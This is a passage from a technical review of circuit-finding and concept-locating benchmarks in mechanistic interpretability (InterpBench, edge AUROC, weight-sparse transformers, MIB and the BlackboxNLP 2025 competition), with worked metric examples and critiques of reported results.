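InterpBench tested how realistic its SIIT networks were by comparing both them and compiled networks with networks trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. On the "x" task, the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix had a KL divergence from the ordinary network's of 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one. InterpBench also ran ACDC at several thresholds, ablated everything ACDC rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed. Across five tasks, the SIIT networks' accuracy had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of the ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks.

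These checks show that SIIT networks resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than compiled networks do. They don't show that SIIT networks resemble language models, because the ordinary networks in the comparison were just as small and also did only one task. The strictness of SIIT may have made its networks slightly less realistic, since networks trained with plain IIT scored slightly better on both checks (0.12 and 0.86), but Gupta and colleagues consider the gap too small to support a conclusion.

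### Grading a method with edge AUROC

Comparing methods at a single score threshold would favour the methods that suit that threshold, so Gupta and colleagues use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers a range of thresholds. Suppose a model has five edges. The two in its circuit score 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold includes one more edge at a time.

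| Lowest score kept | Share of true edges kept | Share of false edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the share of true edges against the share of false edges gives a curve that is at 1/2 for the first third of the horizontal axis and at 1 for the rest. The area under it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

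Edge AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it can be calculated more easily by counting pairs. The two true edges and three false ones make six pairs, and the true edge scores higher in five of them. In the sixth, it scores 0.4 and the false edge scores 0.5. This gives the same AUROC as before, 5/6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

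### What the benchmark found

On the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and two forms of subnetwork probing, one learning a mask over components and the other over edges. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's AUROC on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 would mean no difference.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
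|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Conmy and colleagues earlier found that ACDC and subnetwork probing did about equally well, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand. On models with known circuits, ACDC is clearly ahead of the version of subnetwork probing that masks components. Its lead over the version that masks edges is less certain. Gupta and colleagues ran ten tests, one for each pair of methods, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005.

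They also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, because the difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a small difference.

The low scores for EAP and subnetwork probing may be partly due to how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. Both methods depend on gradients, which were very small in these models, possibly because training continued until the models performed perfectly. EAP-IG also uses gradients but did well.

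### A second look in 2026

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, extended InterpBench to use known circuits as training data. They trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, on 25 models with known circuits, then had it predict the circuits of 16 others. Its median edge AUROC was 0.946, close to that of the established methods.

Of the 84 InterpBench models considered, one had a defective release, and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others once each head's query, key and value inputs were merged. That leaves 35 models, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. An attempt to add models for 30 more TracrBench programs produced only eight usable ones. For 21 of the programs, the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program did not compile in time.

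When they reran the established methods on their 16 test models, the ranking depended on how they calculated AUROC. In their main analysis, they built the curve from circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and EAP-IG had the highest median, ahead of ACDC. When they used every available threshold instead, ACDC came first (0.979), followed by EAP-IG (0.975) and EAP (0.960). The fixed sizes come from a benchmark for larger models and are a poor fit here because half of the test models have at most 262 edges, and 0.1% of 262 is less than one edge.

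EAP's third place is surprising because it was the worst of the five in Gupta and colleagues' evaluation. Here it was well ahead of both versions of subnetwork probing, whose medians were about 0.85. The two evaluations used different models and settings, so it's hard to say what caused the change. But EAP's poor result in the first evaluation now seems more likely to reflect those models and settings than a general weakness of the method.

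Tan and colleagues also show that a method can have a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit, because true edges are rare. In an invented example, a model has 100 edges, of which 5 are true. A method ranks 5 false edges first and the 5 true edges next. Each true edge outranks 90 of the 95 false ones, so the AUROC is 90/95, or about 0.95, but a researcher who keeps the top five edges gets none of the circuit.

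The real results are better than this. Tan and colleagues limited each method to circuits no larger than the true one. At the median, 71% of the edges ACDC returned were correct, and they covered 56% of the true circuit. For EAP-IG, both figures were 58%. Studies that use edge AUROC should also report these two figures, since someone trying to understand a model works with one circuit rather than a ranking of all the model's edges.

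### Is it a worst-case test?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and each does only one task, but they describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that methods that can't find the right circuit in these models won't produce faithful ones in state-of-the-art language models. This would follow if models with known circuits were easier to analyse than language models in every respect.

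These models are certainly easier in that they are smaller. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reuse 84 of the models to test whether AI agents can describe a circuit's components in words. They count an average of 1.94 components per circuit, with a range from 1 to 10. Many of the tasks, such as adding 1 to each number in a list, need only one MLP block. Mueller and colleagues also consider the tasks relatively simple, which they attribute to the circuits being hand-crafted. The largest model in Tan and colleagues' test set has 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

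But the models are harder, or at least stranger, in other ways. Their small gradients could make a method fail that would work on an ordinary network. A method can also score badly because of the ablation it uses. The strictness loss only tests swaps between inputs, so a component outside the circuit can still matter under zero ablation, as does the edge in the compiled "x" model that carries only positions. In the model that tracks the balance of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. A method that uses zero ablation would report such components as important, and these would count as errors against the answer key.

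Known circuits are also less reliable as ground truth when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once. When Gupta and colleagues did this with average values, the models that classify their inputs kept between 63% and 100% accuracy, but the "x" model's accuracy fell to zero. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%, but that is generous for a proportion between 0 and 1. They attribute the drop to the unusual internal states that such a large intervention creates. InterpBench circuits matched the full model closely when Geng and colleagues took the replacement values from other inputs. The circuits are therefore most trustworthy under the kind of intervention used to train them.

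A failure on InterpBench is a reason to investigate a method rather than discard it. Success is also limited evidence, because the training removes much of what makes language models difficult to interpret. SIIT discourages backup components like those in GPT-2 small, and a network trained on one task never has to use the same component for several. As a next step, Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to implement many circuits. Tests on known circuits can't show whether the resulting rankings of methods carry over to ordinary language models. Some researchers instead plant a behaviour in an ordinary model, so they know the behaviour is there but not which circuit produces it.

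### Weight-sparse transformers

Another option is to train a language model whose circuits are simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few enough connections for a person to follow them individually.

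Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was mean-ablated. The nodes are much finer than heads and MLP blocks, and each edge is one nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model also severely damaged the model's performance.

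The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

Researchers used a circuit for closing lists to test their understanding on new inputs. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Comparing the circuit with a known correct circuit would only have confirmed which parts the model uses.

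These models still have no ground-truth circuits. Nobody decided in advance which weights would close a string, and Gao and colleagues found the circuits by pruning, so those circuits can't be used to judge another pruning method. The LessWrong post *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows why this matters. It reproduced the main results on simple English stories, where sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and then tried to make the pruning fail.

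One test replaced the sensible pronouns "he" and "she" with unrelated words, so the model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used prompts in which someone urges "him" or "her", and the right pronoun matches the gender of the first of two names. Pruning used prompts where one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could do well either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that was accurate enough on the original prompts, but many of those circuits followed a rule that the full model does not, and almost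 always chose the wrong pronoun on the same-gender prompts.

The post attributes the problem to the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. Its author also switched from mean to zero ablation because zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for the sparse models themselves, reporting that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be interpreted individually.

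Weight-sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They worked out only three circuits fully by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

To connect this work to ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two models' internal states. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

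## How are circuit-finding methods compared on ordinary language models?

Ordinary language models such as GPT-2 and Llama, unlike known-circuit models, have no known correct circuits to check a method's results against. The next best test is to run every method on the same models and prompts, with the same ablation and scoring formula, and see which method's circuits behave most like the full model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) does this in its circuit-finding track. Its other track is for finding where a model represents a given concept.

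### A shared test

The circuit track uses four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose two of them, IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, because researchers had already studied them heavily. They chose the other two because few researchers had studied them. One is answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt contains the answer. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions split into Easy and Challenge parts.

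The four ordinary models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. GPT-2 small therefore appears only for IOI, while Llama-3.1 appears for every task. A fifth model, from InterpBench, contains a known circuit.

MIB pairs each prompt with one fixed counterfactual input, which supplies the values for everything outside the circuit. This rules out differences in a circuit's score that arise because one researcher used averages and another used values from a single prompt. The output measure is the logit of the right answer to the original prompt minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual. The ablated parts therefore push the model towards a specific wrong answer, as in the earlier invented example where the fully ablated model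 scored −4.

Participants look for circuits on training prompts and adjust their methods on validation prompts. One test set is public and another is private. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that appear in neither the training prompts nor the test prompts that are public. To get a private score, participants upload their circuits to a public leaderboard and the organisers run them. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on MIB, allowed two submissions a week, which made it hard to tune a method to the private prompts by trial and error. Each test set has 1,000 prompts for IOI but only 50 for the multiple-choice task, so the multiple-choice scores are much noisier.

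### Scoring a method instead of a circuit

A method could look good or bad just because of how many edges it keeps, so Mueller and colleagues test each method on circuits of different sizes. Participants submit nine circuits, containing at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges. They can instead submit a score for each edge, and the organisers take the top-scoring edges for each size. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives a curve that ends at 1, because the whole network matches itself.

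Two numbers summarise the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. The two measures separate the two meanings of "faithfulness" described earlier. CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD rewards circuits that do what the model does, mistakes included.

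Suppose a method's circuits have these scores:

| Share of edges kept | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Distance from 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.90

CMD = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.08

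A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of exactly 1 would also get a CPR of 0.90 over this range, because the range is 0.9 wide. The overshoot at 0.5 cancelled out the shortfall in the smaller circuits, so only CMD reflects it. If the third circuit had scored 2.0 instead of 1.1, CPR would have risen to 1.26, which is a large improvement, but CMD would have risen to 0.44, which is much worse.

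Both measures give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with 20% to 100% of the model's edges account for 80% of the score. The 963-edge version of the IOI circuit contains about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges. Circuits of that size or smaller, which a person would have some hope of reading, therefore determine only about 3% of the score.

### Counting edges fairly

Some methods select edges, others select whole components, and a few select individual dimensions of a component's output, which MIB calls neurons. To put them all on one scale, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

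size of C = sum over edges (u, v) in C of (neurons of u in the circuit ÷ all neurons of u)

If a component has 100 outgoing edges, keeping one of them adds 1 to the count, and keeping the whole component adds 100. Keeping a quarter of its neurons, with all the outgoing edges, adds 25. The circuit's size is the total as a percentage of the number of edges in the model.

Selecting a whole component therefore adds many edges to a circuit, especially if the component is in an early layer. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: three to each of the 132 heads in later layers, one to each of the 12 MLP blocks, and one to the output. That is 1.3% of the model's 32,491 edges, so a method that selects whole heads can't include any first-layer head in a circuit limited to 1% of the edges or less. Counting all of a head's edges is reasonable, since a circuit that includes a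 whole head doesn't show which of its connections matter.

### The first results

The table gives scores for a random ranking and six of the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. The individual scores appear in Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The averages are simple means over 11 model-task pairs, with addition and subtraction combined. EAP-IG-inputs is the version of EAP-IG described earlier, and EAP-IG-activations takes its steps in the components' activations instead of the model's input.

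| Method | Selects | Replacement values in the search | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | Edges | Counterfactual | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP | Edges | Counterfactual | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Edges | Counterfactual | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP | Edges | Mean | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Components | Counterfactual | – | 0.89 |
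| Attribution patching | Components | Counterfactual | – | 0.59 |
| Random ranking | – | – | 0.72 | – |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both measures, and every method with a CMD in the table does far better than the random ranking. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to half the network would have a CMD of about 0.75, so the random ranking's 0.72 means it finds almost nothing. Mueller and colleagues also report good results for a method that learns a mask over the edges.

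EAP-IG-inputs beats plain EAP on CPR in all 11 pairings. On CMD, it wins in four pairings, loses in three and ties in four. Its average CMD score is better only because of one pairing, IOI in Qwen-2.5, where it scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. Without that pairing, EAP would have a slightly better average.

Methods that select whole components mostly do badly. Component-level attribution patching has a CPR of 0.30 or less in seven of the 11 pairings, while the same useless set of circuits that gets a CMD of 0.75 would get a CPR of about 0.25. On the multiple-choice task, however, the component-level version with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any listed method in both Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87).

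EAP does much worse when it searches with mean values than with counterfactual values, but the comparison favours the counterfactual version because the benchmark always evaluates circuits with counterfactual values. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between search and evaluation in their Tracr example, where methods missed edges that mattered only under a different ablation.

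Many of the CPR scores are well above 1. On IOI in Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, which can't both describe one set of circuits. The area between a curve and 1 is at least as large as the difference between the area under the curve and 1, so

CMD ≥ |CPR − 1|

and a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. The two scores must come from different circuits. Most likely, one set ranks edges by signed effect, which puts the most helpful edges first, and the other ranks them by the size of their effect in either direction. A method near the top of both rankings has therefore not necessarily found any circuit that is good in both ways.

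### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, ran its competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG give each edge. Their sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for a learned mask, which is slower but more precise. A hybrid that averages all four sets of scores did best overall.

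| | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR, EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| CPR, hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| CMD, EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| CMD, hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The gains are mainly in CPR, where the baseline was already above 1, so they come from circuits that overshoot the full model by even more. The only CMD improvement is on the task with 50 test prompts. The team entered only these three pairings, all on the two smallest models, so the results don't show whether ensembles also help on larger models.

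Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues changed how a method chooses which edges to keep after scoring them. Arad and colleagues describe three changes. The first is to resample the training data many times and drop edges whose scores switch between positive and negative across samples. The second is to reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute value. The third is to choose the edges together using integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, instead of adding them greedily.

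With all three changes, the method beat EAP-IG-inputs on CPR in seven of the nine pairings that Arad and colleagues entered. On CMD, where lower is better, it won three pairings, tied three and lost three, although Arad and colleagues call its CMD scores especially strong. It won by only 0.01 each time, but on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1 it lost with a score of 0.45 against 0.14. Dropping unstable edges is still sensible, because edge scores vary so much between prompts.

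The third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored entire paths through the model, from input to output, in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their method estimates what one path contributes without disturbing other paths that share some of its edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.02, among the best in the competition. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not much better than a random ranking, so testing it only on GPT-2 would have been misleading.

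Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare how much computation the methods need, and most teams left many pairings blank, perhaps for lack of time or hardware. Small differences from the baselines may also be unreliable, because the baseline figures match those from MIB's public test set, even though Arad and colleagues label all the scores as private-set results.

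### Newer entrants

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. For its 2026 workshop, BlackboxNLP (2026) announced a Reproducibility Challenge, in which participants test published interpretability results with stronger baselines, other datasets or other models. The announcement did not include MIB.

Other researchers have also used the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports results for RelP, an existing method that takes its gradients from a simplified replacement for the model. RelP had the best CMD on three of Llama-3.1's five tasks and the second best on the other two. The scores for the competing methods were taken from Mueller and colleagues' paper, and the comparison is meaningful only because both papers used the same test. RelP had some advantage, because its scores are those of its best-performing variant.

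Some scores reported with MIB's metrics cannot be compared across papers because they were measured on different prompts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD for three tasks, but takes only the IOI and multiple-choice prompts from MIB. Its scores on the third task can be compared only with those of the methods it ran on the same prompts.

The choice between CPR and CMD matters even more for two recent methods. Aryaman Arora and colleagues introduced Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) in September 2026. It learns which components to keep while patching everything else, as researchers do when measuring faithfulness. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed JuntaLearner, which instead patches the chosen components. It draws groups of components, patches each group, and becomes more likely to draw those whose removal does the most damage. The groups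 start large and shrink during training. Patching components in groups exposes backups that one-at-a-time tests miss.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on 12 pairings from MIB and compared its circuits with the MAttr circuits released by Arora and colleagues. Both methods selected whole components. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92 (calculated from sums of 1 − CMD of 9.1 and 1.0). MAttr's average is also worse than the 0.72 for random rankings, although that figure comes from a different set of experiments.

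Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that both measures give too much weight to large circuits. They propose a circuit recognition score, which averages faithfulness over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. The score caps faithfulness at 1. In one of their comparisons, on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one method recovered the behaviour in the smallest circuits, while another recovered nothing until its circuits reached about 1% of the model.

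| Measure (higher is better) | Early recovery | Late recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Both of MIB's measures give a better score to the method that fails on small circuits. The proposed score does not always favour JuntaLearner. On MIB, it ranks MAttr higher on faithfulness because MAttr's curve rises earlier.

They also timed the methods, which the competition did not. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching every attention head separately took 97 minutes on the slowest task, while JuntaLearner took about 15. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, separate patching was two to eight times faster than JuntaLearner. Separate patching also gave nearly the same average faithfulness, necessity and specificity across their 15 pairings, so there may be little reason to use a newer method on a small model.

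### Do known circuits predict these rankings?

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues ran several of the same circuit-finding methods on a model with a known circuit and on ordinary language models. Their results allow a first check of whether the methods that find the right edges in the known-circuit model also find the most faithful circuits in ordinary ones. If so, the two kinds of test would support each other. For the known-circuit model, which comes from InterpBench, they report edge AUROC, the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one.

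| Method | AUROC, known-circuit model (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect by replacing its value, has the best CMD in the table and the worst AUROC. EAP with mean values is second best on the known circuit but clearly worse than the other real methods on GPT-2. When CMD is averaged across all the ordinary models, it agrees with AUROC on the order of only one of the six possible pairs of the four gradient methods. EAP-IG-inputs, the best on ordinary models, is the worst of the four on the known circuit.

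This is poor evidence that the rankings really conflict, because AUROC depends on which edges a method ranks highly, while CMD depends on what the resulting circuits do. A circuit can behave correctly with the wrong edges. The difference in metrics may also explain much of the result for mean values, since computing AUROC involves no ablation and so doesn't penalise a method for searching with the "wrong" replacement values. The differences between the four gradient methods are small for a test on a single model.

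Exact patching's score of 0.28 is harder to explain. It means that false edges outrank true ones in 72% of pairs. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but noise from a small sample would normally pull the score towards 0.5, the average for a random ranking, so something more systematic must have gone wrong. A general weakness of exact patching is an unlikely cause, because ACDC also replaces edge values directly, and Tan and colleagues found that it had a median AUROC of 0.979 on 16 InterpBench models when they used every threshold.

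EAP-IG-inputs scored about 0.975 in that evaluation, far above the 0.71 it gets on MIB's single known-circuit model. Because one model is too few, a proper test would run the same methods on many known-circuit models and many ordinary ones, then check whether the methods' average ranking on the known-circuit models predicts their ranking on the ordinary ones. Until someone does this, we shouldn't treat success on known circuits as a reason to expect a high MIB score, or a high MIB score as a reason to think that a method finds the right edges.

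### What a high score leaves open

On the four ordinary models, MIB tests only how a circuit behaves under one kind of ablation, not whether the model actually uses that circuit. Very different circuits can pass such a test. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits share about 4% of their edges, yet both chose the right name on every prompt. Geng and colleagues also found that the worse of two circuits of the same size can score better on faithfulness. MIB's fixed sizes and counterfactuals make the comparison fair, but they don't prevent this.

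The circuit track also doesn't measure whether the full model needs a circuit, or whether the circuit is specific to its task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a score for each, called kill and net. Kill is the damage from patching the circuit while the rest of the model runs normally, divided by the damage from patching every candidate component. Net is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. For example, if patching a circuit removes 80% of the model's IOI performance and an average of 50% of its performance on other tasks, kill is 0.8 and net is 0.3.

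Some methods do well on kill but badly on net score. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks when it ranked heads by signed score, but its net score was negative on three because patching those circuits damaged other tasks more than their own. The top heads it chose for different tasks also overlapped more than those chosen by exact patching, with an average Jaccard index of 0.28 compared with 0.12. Li and Subramani similarly found that removing another task's circuit often damages a task as much as removing its own.

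JuntaLearner beat MAttr on both of these scores, but it had an advantage because, unlike MAttr, it trains by patching the circuit itself. On MIB, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured kill and net only for attention heads, with as few as 17 prompt pairs on some tasks. The scores are more useful as an addition to CPR and CMD than as evidence for a particular method.

MIB also doesn't test whether a circuit found in one model holds in another. Each method is applied separately to every pair of model and task, and its circuits are run only on the model they came from. If a method found the same algorithm for IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, it would score no higher than if it had found two unrelated ones. The private test set checks whether a circuit still works with new names and objects, which is a much smaller change than a new model. MIB can show whether a method works across several models,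 and the path-scoring method's results on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 show that even this can't be assumed.

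## How are methods for locating and describing concepts compared?

A circuit is a list of parts, but a case study usually also includes claims about what the parts represent. Wang and colleagues, for example, claimed that the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name. Benchmarks for such claims either change the supposed concept inside the model and check whether the answer changes as it should, or compare a written description of a part with the correct one.

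### Swapping one variable

MIB's second track takes the first approach. Mueller and colleagues start with an algorithm that the model might follow. For two-digit addition, the algorithm is to add the ones digits, carry 1 if their sum is ten or more, then add the tens digits and the carry. The carry is a causal variable in this algorithm, and the benchmark tests whether anything in the model plays the same role.

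A participant proposes where to look for the carry by choosing a vector (usually the residual stream at one layer and token), a way of rewriting that vector as a set of features, and the features that are supposed to hold the carry.

The test uses the same matched swaps as interchange intervention training (IIT), but leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, 17+25 has a carry and 30+47 does not. If the algorithm works on 17+25 but takes its carry from 30+47, the tens digit becomes 1+2+0 = 3, and the answer changes from 42 to 32. The experimenter makes the same swap in the model by running it on 17+25 with the chosen features set to their values on 30+47. If the model answers 32, the proposal passes. An answer of 42 would suggest that the features are unrelated to the carry, and 77 would suggest that they hold the whole answer.

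The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the two agree:

IIA = share of pairs (b, c) where H(b, with X from c) = N(b, with Π(X) from c)

H is still the algorithm and N the model, but Π(X) is now the set of features said to hold the variable X. The benchmark leaves out prompts that the model answers incorrectly without any swap.

The natural baseline for the carry tests is about 25%, not zero, because a swap that had no effect would be right that often. Half of the tests use random pairs of sums, and in about half of those both sums have the same carry, so nothing should change. The other half use pairs such as 17+75 and 11+71, where the tens digits match but the carry differs.

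For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is the last of A, B, C and D in one prompt, and the second of W, X, Y and Z in the other. Moving the position from the second prompt into the first should produce "B", while moving the letter should produce "X". Swapping an entire vector late in the model can easily produce "X", so the position is harder to isolate than the letter.

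### Raw dimensions, learned directions and SAE features

Mueller and colleagues tested five methods. The crudest swaps the whole vector. Three others learn a mask that marks which features to swap, and differ only in the features they use: the vector's raw dimensions, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or the features of publicly available SAEs.

The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), comes from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It learns its own directions, adjusting them until swaps along them change the model's answers as the algorithm predicts. If the columns of R are the learned directions, which are perpendicular and of length 1, the new vector is

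h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_b)

In an invented two-dimensional example, let h_b = (3, 1), h_c = (1, 5), and the single learned direction be (0.6, 0.8). The component along that direction is 2.6 for h_b and 4.6 for h_c. DAS adds the difference, 2 × (0.6, 0.8), to h_b, which gives (4.2, 2.6). The new vector has h_c's component of 4.6 along the learned direction and keeps h_b's perpendicular component. Both raw dimensions have changed, so no mask over raw dimensions could have made this swap.

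The table gives IIA in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over raw dimensions | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

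Across the models and variables scored with IIA, DAS had the best average in 17 of 18 cases. SAE features averaged between 1 and 14 points lower than raw dimensions in all 16 cases where Mueller and colleagues tested both. At the best layer, SAE features scored higher than raw dimensions in three cases, each by one point.

The comparison between DAS and SAEs is unequal because DAS learns its features using the algorithm's predictions, whereas an SAE learns its features before anyone has chosen a task, and the algorithm only helps to select among them. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that learn without such help. Its lead shows that someone who already has a variable in mind should probably use DAS. MIB does not test how well SAEs suggest variables nobody had thought of, so the result is not evidence that they do this badly.

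The comparison between SAE features and raw dimensions is much fairer, because both use the same kind of mask and neither was built for the task. Its result is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs, although it applies only to the SAEs tested.

Mueller and colleagues used a separate measure for IOI. They tested whether methods could swap the S-inhibition heads' position signal without their name signal, and the reverse, and scored each method by its squared error in predicting the logit difference. DAS had errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best assignment of whole heads. The two signals therefore seem partly separable, but even DAS is typically off by about 1.5 logits.

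### Is a low score the method's fault?

Every method did badly on the carry. In Gemma-2, their averages ranged from 29% to 33%, not far above the 25% for a swap with no effect. The methods did somewhat better in Llama-3.1, perhaps because a two-digit number is one token in Llama but two in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly, which these methods would miss.

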